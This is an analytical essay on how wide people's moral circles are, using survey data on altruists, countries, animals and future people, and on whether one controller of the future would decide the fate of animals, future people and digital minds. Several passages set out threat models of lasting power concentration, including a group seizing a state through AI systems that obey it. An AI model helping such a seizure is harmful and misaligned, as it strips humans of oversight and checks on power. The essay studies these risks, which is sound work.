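People who make unusual sacrifices for strangers provide another test. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* compared 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 demographically similar adults. Both groups of altruists showed more concern than the comparison group for every category of people except family and friends, and for dolphins, chimpanzees and cows. Only the effective altruists showed more concern for fish, chickens and bees, and neither group differed from the comparison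 group on plants or natural landscapes.

The organ donors are more informative than the effective altruists. Singer is a prominent figure in effective altruism, so its members may have learned to care about strangers and animals from the same books. Giving a kidney to a stranger doesn't require any view about animals, so the donors' greater concern for some animals suggests that the two kinds of concern are connected.

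The sample of donors is small, so a difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations could easily have gone unnoticed. Donors may therefore also care somewhat more about chickens than other people do. Most participants came from Western countries, so the connection may not hold elsewhere.

People with wider concern didn't always care more about those close to them. Effective altruists showed less concern for family and friends than the organ donors or the comparison group did. Similarly, *Rethinking vegetarianism* (Nezlek, 2025) found that vegetarians in one American and two Polish samples gave less importance than non-vegetarians to benevolence, a value that mainly concerns the welfare of people one knows. The organ donors cared about family and friends as much as the comparison group did, so caring about strangers doesn't require caring less about one's family.

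The two groups of altruists also differed in how willing they were to accept harming a few people to benefit many. Effective altruists were more willing than donors by 1.18 standard deviations, and more willing than ordinary adults by 0.96. Two controllers with similarly wide moral circles could therefore treat the people inside them quite differently.

### Nature before human outsiders

In three studies with 985 participants, Rottman and colleagues found that more than a third gave animals and ecosystems greater moral worth than human outsiders (people from marginalised or stigmatised groups). They called these participants "tree-huggers" and those with the opposite priorities "human-lovers". Tree-huggers were more inclined to attribute mental capacities to animals and less inclined to attribute them to outsiders. This fits the idea that moral concern depends partly on whose minds people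 recognise, though here too, moral concern could instead influence whose minds they recognise.

About a third of people rate the environment above the human out-group, but many would do so even if breadth of concern were a fairly strong general trait. In Crimston and colleagues' first study, the human out-group scored only about a point higher than the environment on average, on a scale from 0 to 9. Given the spread of scores and the correlation of 0.15 between the two, about 36 per cent of people would rate the environment higher. If the correlation were 0.81, about 24 per cent still would. The low correlation is therefore better evidence for separate traits than the number of people who rate the environment higher is.

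Rottman and colleagues also found that tree-huggers and human-lovers had the same total moral concern. It would be easy to conclude that concern is a fixed budget, so that caring more about nature means caring less about people. But equal totals are compatible with the opposite, as four invented people show:

| Person | Nature (0–9) | Human outsiders (0–9) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, tree-hugger | 9 | 8 | 17 |
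| Ben, tree-hugger | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Carla, human-lover | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| David, human-lover | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The tree-huggers and the human-lovers each have an average total of 10, but Anna and Carla care far more than Ben and David about both nature and people.

The larger international surveys that Law and colleagues analysed are also evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of moral concern to divide. At least 25 per cent of participants valued nature over humans and about 35 per cent valued humans over nature, but there was no consistent evidence that valuing nature more went with valuing humans less. Putting nature first was linked to somewhat more bias against out-groups, but it was more strongly linked to support for protecting the environment.

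### A hundred moral units

Waytz and colleagues tested the idea of a budget more directly. They asked 131 Americans to divide 100 "moral units" among 16 circles, from immediate family to "all things in existence". More conservative participants gave a larger share to humans (a correlation of 0.32). But every unit a participant gave to an animal was one fewer for a human, so the task couldn't show whether people who care more about humans also care more about animals.

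When another 263 people could hand out as many units as they liked, the correlation fell to 0.14, though the drop could be due to chance. Politics didn't predict how many units people gave in total, so Waytz and colleagues concluded that liberals and conservatives have the same amount of moral regard but distribute it differently.

The evidence about the total is weak, however, because participants gave out anywhere from 10 to 10⁵³ units, and a few enormous totals would outweigh everyone else's. The researchers got the same result without the most extreme participant, but other very large totals could still have dominated it. Comparing the number of digits in each total would have been a better test.

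In other studies by Waytz and colleagues, liberals also identified more with all of humanity, and conservatives more with their own country. So in the United States, people who give a larger share of their concern to animals and nature also tend to feel closer to distant humans. This is modest evidence for a general preference for wide moral circles, although some people who prioritize nature feel distant from human outsiders.

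### Future people and machines

If breadth of concern were a single trait, the same kinds of people should show more concern for every group. Liberals were more protective of sentient AI and less speciesist than conservatives, and women were slightly more universalist and less speciesist than men. But neither politics nor sex made much difference in the European polls about future generations. Concern for future people may therefore be partly separate from other kinds of concern, or the polls' statement may have been so easy to agree with that the differences didn't show.

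There is little direct evidence, because the Moral Expansiveness Scale doesn't include future people or machines. Martínez and Winter asked the same Americans about people abroad, animals, future people and sentient AI, but the average ratings for each group can't show whether the same individuals rated all four highly. The study of altruists also collected data on future-oriented thinking and attitudes to animals, which its researchers plan to report separately. Correlating those answers with concern for strangers would address this question better than more averages would.

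### Strangers at home and strangers abroad

Even concern for other people may not be a single trait. In the $1,000 task that Cappelen and colleagues ran in 60 countries, the correlation between universalism towards strangers at home and universalism towards foreigners was only 0.32 across individuals and 0.48 across countries.

The figure for individuals is probably too low, because so few answers lie behind each score. The country averages are much less noisy, but the link is still modest:

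variance that the two country scores share = 0.48² ≈ 23 per cent

Nationalism may explain part of the gap. A man who treats every compatriot like a brother but gives foreigners nothing would score 50 on the domestic questions and 0 on the foreign ones. His domestic universalism score would be a very poor guide to how he treats foreigners.

### Countries in more than one survey

Some countries rank very differently depending on whom the survey is about. India, China and Nigeria show how much the order can change.

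| Country | Strangers: share of money given to the more distant person | Animals: say farmed animals' welfare is important to them | Future people: average rating of duties to them (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | About 26%, among the eight lowest of 60 countries | 85% | 5.19, third of 7 countries |
| China | About 26%, lowest of 60 | 82% | 4.99, fourth of 7 |
| Nigeria | Among the four highest of 60 | 78%, lowest of 14 countries | Not included |

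Nigeria ranks near the top for strangers and at the bottom for farmed animals. India ranks near the bottom for strangers, yet Faunalytics reports that Indians found eating animals harder to justify than people in the other 22 countries did. But India's 85 per cent on the welfare question in the table is slightly below the overall 87 per cent, so its unusual attitude may be more about eating animals than about their welfare.

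The three surveys recruited people in different ways and asked different kinds of questions. Dividing money forces a choice between two people, whereas someone can call animal welfare important and accept every duty to future people without giving anything up. Some of the changes in rank may therefore be due more to differences between the surveys than to differences between the countries.

Asking a different question about the same beings can also reverse the order of countries. Americans were much more likely than Chinese respondents to agree that food animals feel pain as humans do. But Faunalytics' *Comparing Beliefs About Fishes And Chickens & Their Relation To Animal-Positive Behaviors* found that people in China, India and Brazil were more likely than people in the United States and Canada to pledge to change their diet or to sign a petition on animal welfare. Pledges are easy to break,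 but to the extent that they show concern, people in China showed more than people in the United States.

Japan is just as hard to rank by breadth of concern. It came last of the seven countries for duties to future people, but Japanese players, unlike Americans, treated machines as well as they treated humans.

Researchers can reasonably rank countries on one question about one group if the samples are good and the question means the same thing everywhere. For example, Ethiopians were more even-handed than Chinese respondents when dividing money between strangers and people closer to them. This doesn't show that Ethiopia has a wider moral circle than China, because that also depends on how Ethiopians and Chinese people regard animals, future people and machines, and on how much weight the ranking gives to each group.

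## The argument that a controller's moral circle would decide how most beings fare

However wide people's moral circles are overall, a chicken's life may depend on whether the people with power over it care about chickens. The argument about a single controller applies the same thought to nearly every being there will ever be. It has four premises:

1. One actor could gain lasting control of most of the world's resources.
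2. Most beings in that future would be animals, future people or artificial minds.
3. How those beings fare would depend on whether the controller counts them, meaning that it grants them moral standing.
4. Possible controllers differ in which beings they count.

If all four premises are true, the fate of most beings would depend on who gained control. The fourth premise, which compares possible controllers, matters only if the other three hold.

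In a draft research proposal, Aird reconstructs the reasoning behind the Sentience Institute's strategy, which is a similar argument that doesn't assume a controller. It starts from the claim that most suffering and well-being may occur more than a century from now, and that much of it may be experienced by beings to whom people would by default give little or no moral concern. In that argument, the values of society as a whole shape the outcome, whereas with a single controller, the values of a few people could shape it.

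### Could anyone gain lasting control?

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, lists concentrated power among the things that could prevent a very good future. It is part of MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025), which treats the best futures as a narrow target that people are unlikely to hit by accident. If only a few people hold power, there is less chance that any of them has the right moral view.

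For one actor to gain control, it would first have to pull far ahead of everyone else. Economies that grow at the same rate keep their relative sizes for ever. But suppose AI does most of the work in a country that produces 20 per cent of the world's output, so that its economy grows by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent:

its output ÷ everyone else's after t years = 0.25 × (1.30 ÷ 1.03)ᵗ

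The country would produce about 90 per cent of the world's output after 15 years and 99 per cent after 26. That is a demanding assumption, since rivals would have 15 years to copy the technology, buy it or go to war. A small group might move faster by seizing a state whose army and police already relied on AI systems that obeyed the group.

The actor would also have to stop depending on other people. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. Forethought expects human labour to lose its economic value after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any mental work a person can). If so, a general strike would do a controller very little harm.

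Control would then have to last, but dictators die and their heirs often want something else. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes one way to protect humans and animals in a world where digital minds (conscious minds that run on computers) vastly outnumber them. It involves creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold those protections and will design the next generation to want the same. A controller could use the same method to preserve almost any values, including cruel ones.

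Forethought warns, however, that competition and natural selection may determine the future instead of human choice. In that case no actor's moral circle would matter much, and the argument would fail at its first step. Nobody can yet put a reliable probability on one actor gaining lasting control, so everything that follows applies only if that happens.

### Who would live in that future?

As worded, the second premise is nearly impossible to deny, because any being on Earth that might matter, apart from the people alive today, is an animal, a future person or an artificial mind. It is harder to say which of these groups would be largest, and whether the largest would also have the most at stake.

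Insects are by far the most numerous group today. The table uses rounded figures from Anthis and Paez (2021). The last column shows how much weight one animal would need, relative to one human, for its whole group to count as much as humanity.

| Group | Alive at one time | For each human | Weight at which the group equals humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Domestic animals, mainly chickens and fish | 100 billion | 12.5 | 0.08 |
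| Wild birds and mammals | 1 trillion | 125 | 0.008 |
| Insects and other tiny wild animals | 1 quintillion | 125 million | 0.000000008 |

A person who gives a chicken or a farmed fish a tenth of a human's moral weight, after accounting for the chance that it isn't sentient, should conclude that domestic animals together matter more than humanity. On the same measure, insects together would matter more than humanity if each had just one 125-millionth of a human's weight. It is hard to be confident that an insect's weight is lower than that, yet almost nobody acts as if insects matter more than people.

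The figures for wild animals come from a 2009 estimate and include no separate number for wild fish. Anthis and Paez say that people kill trillions of fish, by decompression or suffocation in air. According to Forethought, people also kill about 200 million chickens a day, or 73 billion a year. That is several times the number of meat chickens alive at any moment, because most live for only a few weeks.

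Estimates of future populations depend almost entirely on their assumptions. In his talk *What does the future ask of us?*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen supposes that at least 10¹⁶ people (ten million billion) will live in the future, and uses the number to show how rare misfortunes add up. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills young children, affects one in 320,000 newborns in the United States. At that rate, it would affect about 31 billion future children.

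If 10 billion people were alive at a time and each lived for 80 years, it would take 80 million years for 10¹⁶ people to be born. In that time, today's insect population would produce at least 8 × 10²⁵ insects, assuming each lives a year or less. Insects would outnumber future people by 8 billion to one. Future people would be the largest group only if most wild animals disappeared and nobody created artificial minds in large numbers.

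Anthis and Paez also cite a far larger estimate, that humanity's population could reach 10³⁸ if it spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 10³⁸ people would need the entire output of about 26 trillion Suns. The estimate is easier to believe for minds that run on efficient computers. Simpler minds would need even less energy, so the largest group in such a future might be simple artificial minds.

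Shulman and Bostrom explain why the number of digital minds could grow quickly, though they don't estimate it. Anyone with the hardware can copy software almost instantly, whereas a human takes nine months to gestate and many years to grow up. If there were a million digital minds and the number doubled every month, they would outnumber humans after 13 months and today's insects after 40. Hardware and energy would probably run short well before then.

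Digital minds could also take little energy to support. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life for the same energy. They think it likely that digital minds with enough hardware could think thousands of times faster than people. A mind that ran 1,000 times faster would experience 1,000 years in one calendar year, though it would need much more hardware.

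This assumes that digital minds can be sentient and that somebody has a reason to build them. *Digital Minds*, a survey of open research questions, points out that the designs that produce consciousness may have little or no commercial value. If so, and if moral standing depends on sentience, a controller could fill galaxies with computers without creating one new being that matters morally.

| Future | What it assumes | Largest group |
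|---|---|---|
| Earth stays much as it is | Wild habitats survive | Insects |
| 10¹⁶ more people | Humanity lasts for tens of millions of years | Insects, unless most wild habitats disappear |
| Mass copying of digital minds on Earth | The minds are sentient, and there is enough hardware | Digital minds, if they overtake insects |
| 10³⁸ minds across many galaxies | Expansion into space, with efficient computers | Artificial minds, perhaps very simple ones |

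The largest group may not have the most welfare at stake. Shulman and Bostrom consider how welfare might change with the size of a mind. Vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most welfare if welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to run a mind, while a few giant minds would if it grows faster. They think it would be a slightly suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be the most efficient.

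*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* calls a being that gets far more well-being out of resources than any human could a "super-beneficiary", and gives the ease of copying minds as one reason to expect such beings. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* replies that this conflates unusual individuals with large populations, since a huge population of ordinary minds can also outweigh humanity. A controller that cared about total well-being would treat the two cases alike. A controller that compared individuals' claims might put a single super-beneficiary ahead of a human, but not any one of a billion ordinary digital minds.

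The controller would also influence which beings exist. Sebo observes that people are already creating new beings that have moral standing or might have it in future. A controller could decide which group was the largest by banning digital minds or by paving over the habitats of most insects.

### Would being counted make the difference?

Anthis and Paez argue that atrocities always go against their victims' interests, so people would commit fewer atrocities if they gave those interests more consideration. If Europeans before the nineteenth century had considered Africans' interests more fully, the transatlantic slave trade could have ended much sooner.

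But people often say that a being counts and then treat it badly, as many meat-eaters do with farmed animals. Anthis and Paez therefore distinguish the moral circle that people report from the one their choices imply. They think that in some societies the reported circle is now widening to include more animals, while factory farming has clearly narrowed the circle implied by people's choices.

This distinction creates a problem for premise 3. If "counts" describes how the controller chooses to treat a being, the premise is nearly true by definition and therefore uninformative. If it describes what the controller sincerely believes, the premise is a prediction that could be false. The surveys in earlier sections mostly measured beliefs, so this second version is more useful to test.

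#### Economic pressure

Farmers crowd chickens into dark sheds to lower costs, not out of hatred, and a farmer who spent much more per bird than her rivals would lose customers. Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, considers the view that such economic forces drive history and that moral attitudes merely follow. On this view, slavery may have ended because industry made slaves obsolete, not because abolitionists persuaded anyone. Baumann thinks economic forces and moral attitudes probably influence each other.

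The abolition of the British slave trade is evidence that values can override profit. Anthis and Paez cite historical research that found the trade was highly profitable in the years before Parliament outlawed it in 1807, and conclude that a social movement with moral aims was the main cause of abolition. This is only one case, however, and historians have debated it.

Self-interest can also make lives better without anyone intending it. Forethought points out that very few people have ever tried to make the whole world rich, yet humanity is vastly richer than it was a few centuries ago, largely because trade benefits both sides. But trade protects only those who can refuse a bad deal. Chickens can't refuse one, and a company could design digital minds that never complain.

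A controller would face much less economic pressure than a farmer does. Shulman and Bostrom expect that competition could push the wages of digital minds down towards what they need to survive, and lead their owners to delete outdated minds and replace them with more productive ones. A controller without rivals could stop such practices without being outcompeted, so competition would be a poor excuse for letting them continue. Factory farming is therefore an imperfect guide to what a controller would do, since some farmers might treat their animals better if it wouldn't bankrupt them.

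#### Technology that removes the motive

Cultivated meat, grown from animal cells without raising and slaughtering animals, could end factory farming even if nobody came to care more about chickens. If it tasted the same as chicken and was cheaper, even a controller indifferent to chickens would switch to it, but if it cost 5 per cent more, the controller would need to care about them a little to make the switch.

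*Why I prioritize moral circle expansion*, an essay by a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, accepts part of this. It predicts that factory farming is unlikely to continue into the far future, because raising whole animals is an inefficient way to make food. But it warns that more efficient practices could also cause suffering. Powerful beings might use weaker ones for labour, experiments, entertainment or revenge. Some people also enjoy power over others in a way that they don't enjoy power over a barren landscape, and a machine that felt nothing would not satisfy them, even if it worked just as well.

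New technology can also depend on moral concern. Baumann gives the example of people speeding up the development of cultivated meat because they care about animals. Most wild animals that starve or die of disease do so without anyone wanting it, so there is often no motive for harm that technology could remove. An indifferent controller would have no reason to help them, however cheap the technology became.

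#### Useful beings

A controller might look after its digital workers just as a haulier services his lorries. If contented workers made fewer mistakes, a controller would want them content even if it thought they had no moral standing.

Usefulness protects beings only partly, however. Breeders have made chickens more profitable by making them grow faster, but according to Anthis and Paez, some now grow so fast that they collapse under their own weight, and others die because their organs can't keep up. *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* also suggests that punishment may motivate workers better than reward does, judging by how evolution has used pain.

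Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made animals' worst pains more intense than their best pleasures, because an animal can lose its whole reproductive future by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal or mating can gain it nearly as much. This might not apply to digital minds, since an engineer would be free to build minds that felt pleasure as intensely as animals feel pain. Whether a purely selfish controller would want such minds depends on which design works best, and nobody knows that yet.

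Even well-treated workers could lose their protection once they became obsolete, because a controller that valued them only for their work would have no reason to keep them running.

#### Help from outsiders

Beings that the controller ignores might still be helped by others who care about them. Forethought describes how people with different values could make "moral trades". For example, someone who cares about birds can pay the owner of a caged bird to free it, even if the owner doesn't care about birds. In the same way, a minority that cared about digital minds could pay the majority to treat those minds better.

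Suppose a controller owns 99 per cent of all resources and keeps its digital workers in misery because treating them well would take 0.1 per cent of all resources. The owners of the remaining 1 per cent could offer the controller 0.2 per cent in return for good treatment. The controller would gain 0.1 per cent overall and the workers would live well, even though the controller still had no moral concern for them.

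Baumann is hopeful for a similar reason. Society stuns animals before slaughter and enforces basic welfare laws even though people care fairly little about farmed animals, and he thinks these measures prevent a large part of the suffering that would otherwise occur. A little concern might therefore achieve a lot. He adds that this works only if the concern covers all sentient beings, since people who love dogs often do nothing for pigs.

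The trade also depends on the controller respecting other people's property. An actor strong enough to hold 99 per cent of everything could probably take the last 1 per cent as well, and Forethought lists concentrated power among the things that would stop moral trade from producing a very good future. Another danger is blackmail. If Bob cares about animals, Alice can threaten to torment them unless he hands over his money, so the animals may be worse off because he cares. This objection to premise 3 is therefore strong when many actors hold power, but much weaker when only one does.

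#### Changes of mind

Christiano (2013) argues in *Against moral advocacy* that changing society's long-term values is unlikely to be a reasonable goal for altruists. According to Anthis and Paez, one of his reasons is that people's values change as they reflect. If so, a controller's moral circle on the day it takes power may be weak evidence of how it will treat anyone a thousand years later.

Forethought doubts that a global dictator would work out what makes the future valuable and then pursue it, though a surprising number of people who read its drafts expected even a dictator to do so. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken, and a controller could use superintelligent AI in the same way. A controller could also hear a good argument for caring about insects and still choose not to care about them.

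A critic commenting on *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* argues that speciesist designers might still build an AI that learns values well enough not to repeat their mistake, so the designers may not need a wide moral circle. But if that AI ran the world and treated animals well because it had learned to value them, it would be the controller, and premise 3 would still hold. The critic's point is better evidence against judging a future controller by the people who build it than against premise 3.

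### The same circle with opposite results

Even a controller that sincerely includes a being in its moral circle may do nothing for it. The controller might give the being little weight, doubt that it can feel, or decide that treating it well would take too many resources.

Imagine two possible controllers, Ruth and Felix. Each would run the economy with 100 billion digital workers, and each grants moral standing to every human and every digital worker. By default, a worker's life would be miserable (−5 on a scale where 0 is neutral). Spending $10 a year on each worker would make its life good (+5). Ruth and Felix would each pay up to $100 a year to give a human the same improvement, so they will spend the money on a worker if:

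weight × chance that the worker is sentient × $100 > $10

| | Ruth | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Includes digital workers | Yes | Yes |
| Weight of a worker's interests (human = 1) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Believed chance that workers are sentient | 60% | 25% |
| Most they would pay per worker | $30 | $5 |
| Spends the $10 | Yes | No |
| Welfare of each worker, if sentient | +5 | −5 |
| Total welfare of 100 billion workers | +500 billion | −500 billion |

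Felix isn't especially callous. If he gave workers as much weight as Ruth does, he would pay up to $12.50 and their lives would be good. The same would happen if he shared only her belief about sentience, though he would then pay up to $12. He would also pay if the improvement cost $4. If the workers turned out to feel nothing, Ruth would be wasting $1 trillion a year.

A third possible controller, Ingrid, gives digital minds no moral standing. She also distrusts them and refuses to build any, so their total welfare in her world is zero. If digital minds can suffer, Felix would do them far more harm than Ingrid would, even though he gives them moral standing.

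Premise 3 is therefore too simple. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* is probably right that the more fully people include a being, the more others should expect them to respect its interests. But how such beings fare also depends on what else the controller weighs, and on whether the controller creates them.

### How far a little concern would go

If a controller were very rich, even slight concern for other beings might be enough for them to fare well, because helping them would take such a small share of its resources. Shulman and Bostrom consider a future in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. Someone who wants only to maximise total welfare would consider this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might consider it at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything for themselves. If the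 world were a billion times richer than today, humans' 0.01 per cent would still be 100,000 times everything humanity has now.

By the same reasoning, any group whose needs are small compared with the controller's wealth would be protected. Forethought explains that wealth might help because people's selfish wants tend to run out before their altruistic ones do. Someone who owns nine houses gains little from a tenth, but the tenth person she rescues gains as much as the first.

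Today's billionaires give little reason to expect a controller to be generous. Forethought puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of that return. A controller might also never run out of selfish wants, since it could always want more galaxies, shrines to itself or blissful copies of itself. Every resource it spent on others would then be one it wanted for itself.

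### What is good for them, and whether to create them

Two controllers can give a being the same weight and still disagree about what is good for it. Suppose one thinks a being's life goes well if it gets what it wants. Shulman and Bostrom note that a designer could build minds with wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. This controller could fill a galaxy with such minds and regard it as a paradise. The other, who thinks only pleasure is good for anyone, might see nothing of value there.

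Wild animals are a more familiar example. In *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, Vinding quotes the researcher Brian Tomasik as saying that most people who care about wild animals in a general way conclude that their habitats should be preserved. If most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, as some writers believe, preserving habitats would preserve that suffering too. Two controllers who loved animals might therefore treat a rainforest in opposite ways if only one of them feared for the animals' welfare.

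Views about creating happy lives could make an even larger difference. On some views Shulman and Bostrom describe, failing to fill the future with happy digital minds would be a catastrophe. But a controller could care about every existing being and still see no reason to create more.

Anthis and Paez offer a thought experiment that could divide two controllers who both count every sentient being. Each can create a new world with a 99 per cent chance that every life in it is wonderful and a 1 per cent chance that every life is worse than any human has ever endured. If the misery is as bad as the happiness is good, the gamble is worth taking:

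0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.98

If the misery is 200 times as bad, the result is negative:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01

The break-even point is 99 times. One controller would create the world and the other would leave it empty, although neither excludes anyone.

Counting more beings can also hurt those who already count. Anthis and Paez call this the risk of over-expansion. When a community shares fixed resources among many more individuals, each gets less, and if the newcomers don't have moral standing, the community has wronged the original members for no moral gain. They reply that people have historically wrongly excluded others far more often than they have wrongly included them. They also recommend including all sentient beings because, on most moral views, such beings matter at least somewhat.

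But humans could lose out even if the newcomers did deserve to be included. Suppose a controller gives each of 8 billion people an income of $10,000 a year, which costs $80 trillion. If it then divided the same sum equally among those people and 800 billion digital minds, each would get about $99. A digital mind might live comfortably on that, but a human would starve, even though the controller gave them equal weight.

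Shulman and Bostrom suggest limiting how fast digital minds may multiply, for example by requiring anyone who creates one to put up enough money to support it. Such a limit need not mean that digital minds matter less, since societies would probably also restrict human reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

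## How much it matters who the controller is

The imaginary Ruth, Felix and Ingrid would give digital workers very different lives. Premise 4 is that the real actors who might gain control also differ in which beings they count. If they all counted the same beings, it would matter much less which of them gained control.

### Drawing a controller at random

Nobody has surveyed possible controllers, so a reasonable starting point is to imagine drawing one from the general population. Country explains about 4 per cent of the variance in moral expansiveness and 8.4 per cent of the variance in universalism. Suppose Lina comes from a country whose average is one standard deviation above the mean of all countries, and Marek from a country one standard deviation below it. If scores follow a bell curve and the unit is the standard deviation of all individuals' scores, then for universalism:

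gap between the two countries' averages = 2 × √0.084 ≈ 0.58

spread of the difference between two people = √(2 × 0.916) ≈ 1.35

gap ÷ spread ≈ 0.43

If scores follow a bell curve, a ratio of 0.43 means that Lina will have the higher score about 67 per cent of the time. For moral expansiveness, where countries differ less, the figure is about 61 per cent. If nationality made no difference, it would be 50 per cent.

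Measurement error makes both figures too low, because it adds to the spread but hardly changes the gap. The moral expansiveness scale's internal consistency of 0.92 suggests that about 8 per cent of the variance is noise. Universalism scores are noisier. Their domestic and foreign halves correlate at only 0.32. If both halves are attempts to measure one trait, a standard formula gives the share of the variance that isn't noise:

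2 × 0.32 ÷ (1 + 0.32) ≈ 0.48

| | Moral expansiveness | Universalism |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the countries' averages | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Spread of the difference between two people | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| Chance that Lina scores higher | 61% | 67% |
| Spread without the estimated noise | 1.33 | 0.90 |
| Chance that Lina scores higher without the noise | 62% | 74% |

The 74 per cent is probably too high, since some people treat compatriots and foreigners differently, and the formula counts the difference as noise. The 62 per cent is probably too low, because internal consistency misses anything that affects all of a person's answers on a particular day.

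Responses overlap even between the two countries furthest apart, Ethiopia and China. Ethiopians gave the more distant person a share about 20 percentage points larger, on average, than Chinese respondents did, and Cappelen and colleagues' figures imply a standard deviation of about 14 points within a country. A random Ethiopian would therefore be more universalist than a random Chinese person roughly 84 per cent of the time, before any correction for noise.

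While 27 per cent of respondents split the money equally, 17 per cent gave the more distant person at most a fifth of it. If that 17 per cent were thinking only about the gift, they count a stranger at most a quarter as much as someone close to them. The chance that a controller drawn at random would be impartial between people is therefore more than one in four, and the chance that they would be heavily partial is about one in six. So premise 4 seems to be true of strangers, but mainly because people within the same country differ from each other.

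### Limits that everyone shares

The between-country share measures how much of the variation in people's moral concern lies between countries. It doesn't measure how much people care. If everyone gave insects no weight, there would be no variation, and insects would fare equally badly whoever was in charge.

Suppose a fraction p of possible controllers would protect some group. The chance that two controllers drawn at random would treat the group differently is:

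2 × p × (1 − p)

| Share who would protect the group | Chance that two controllers differ | What the group can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | Neglect under almost anyone |
| 30% | 42% | It depends heavily on who wins |
| 50% | 50% | It depends most on who wins |
| 98% | 4% | Protection under almost anyone |

Premise 4 therefore matters most for groups that people disagree about, which may include sentient machines. Insects are probably closer to the top row, so replacing one controller with another would rarely help them. They would need most people's beliefs to change.

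People in different countries also tend to favour the same groups. Family came first almost everywhere, and friends came second in 42 of the 60 countries. A controller's nationality may therefore have more effect on how steeply its concern falls with social distance than on whom it favours.

But small differences in attitude can have enormous effects. At the weight Felix gave digital workers, he would pay for their good treatment only if he thought them more likely than not to be sentient. If two controllers shared his weights but put the chance of sentience at 49 and 51 per cent, their views would be almost identical, yet 100 billion workers would be miserable under the first and live well under the second. An accurate survey would find hardly any difference between the two controllers, so it would badly mislead anyone who used it to predict the workers' lives.

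### How people come to power

A real controller would probably resemble past rulers, who have mostly been rich men past their youth. All three traits go with slightly less universalism. Cappelen and colleagues found that men gave 2 points less than women, that an 80-year-old gave about 4.7 points less than a 20-year-old, and that richer people gave slightly less than others. A rich man of 70 might score 5 or 6 points lower than a 30-year-old woman with a modest income. That is less than half a standard deviation, so age, sex and wealth alone would narrow a controller's concern only a little.

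Personality could make a much larger difference. Suppose one person in 100 is cruel to anyone outside a small circle, and such people are 50 times as likely as others to seize control, perhaps because they are willing to kill their rivals:

cruel share of controllers = (1 × 50) ÷ (1 × 50 + 99 × 1) ≈ 34 per cent

The factor of 50 is invented to illustrate how a trait that few survey respondents have could be common among controllers. People who prefer hierarchy between human groups are also more likely to approve of exploiting animals. If such people seek power more often than others, or are better at winning it, controllers would tend to have narrower concern for both people and animals than the general population.

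The selection of who gains power could also favor people with broad moral concern. A politician who needs allies from many regions and religions has a reason to care about them all, or at least to appear to. Chickens and digital minds can't vote or fight, so no one needs them as allies, and this kind of selection would do little for them.

### One controller or many

Suppose 30 per cent of people would protect digital minds, and a billion such minds exist. A single controller would protect all of them or none. If a thousand owners had a million minds each, about 300 of the owners would protect theirs. The expected number is the same in both cases:

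one controller: 0.3 × 1 billion = 300 million

a thousand owners: 1,000 × 0.3 × 1 million = 300 million

With a single controller, there is a 70 per cent chance that no minds are protected. With a thousand owners, the number protected would nearly always be within about 30 million of 300 million. Anyone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome should therefore prefer many owners.

The expected number of protected digital minds is the same under one controller as under many owners only if three conditions hold. The controller must come from the same population as the owners, those who would protect digital minds must own as many as the others do, and no owner can influence another. The expected benefit is the same only if each extra protected mind also adds the same amount of good.

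The last condition fails when there is a threshold. Suppose a rare bird will survive if a tenth of its habitat does. If the habitat has a thousand owners and 30 per cent of them care about birds, they will almost certainly save the bird, whereas a single controller has only a 30 per cent chance of doing so. But if a virus will wipe out the bird unless every owner vaccinates the flocks on his land, a thousand owners acting separately will almost certainly fail, while a single controller still has a 30 per cent chance of saving it.

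Majority voting among the thousand owners also creates a threshold. A group that 30 per cent of them would protect gets nothing, while a group that 60 per cent would protect almost certainly gets full protection. Majority rule is therefore better than a random controller for groups that most people care about and worse for the rest.

The possibility of trade is a reason to prefer many owners to one. If each of the 300 caring owners paid a different indifferent owner to treat his minds well, 600 million minds would be protected instead of 300 million. If one indifferent controller owned everything, nobody else would have anything to trade with him.

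Blackmail could undo some of this benefit, whereas a sole controller would be safe from it because no rival would control any minds.

Competition could also slowly undo the protection. If good treatment is expensive, the holdings of owners who provide it might grow by 3 per cent a year while everyone else's grow by 4 per cent. If the owners who provide it started with 30 per cent of all holdings, they would have about 14 per cent after a century. A world of many owners is therefore better for digital minds if the owners can trade but can't threaten or outcompete each other, and that would take laws and someone to enforce them.

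### Coherent extrapolated volition

It would matter less who gained control if every controller would reach the same views after enough thought. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed designing a superintelligent AI around this hope. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together.

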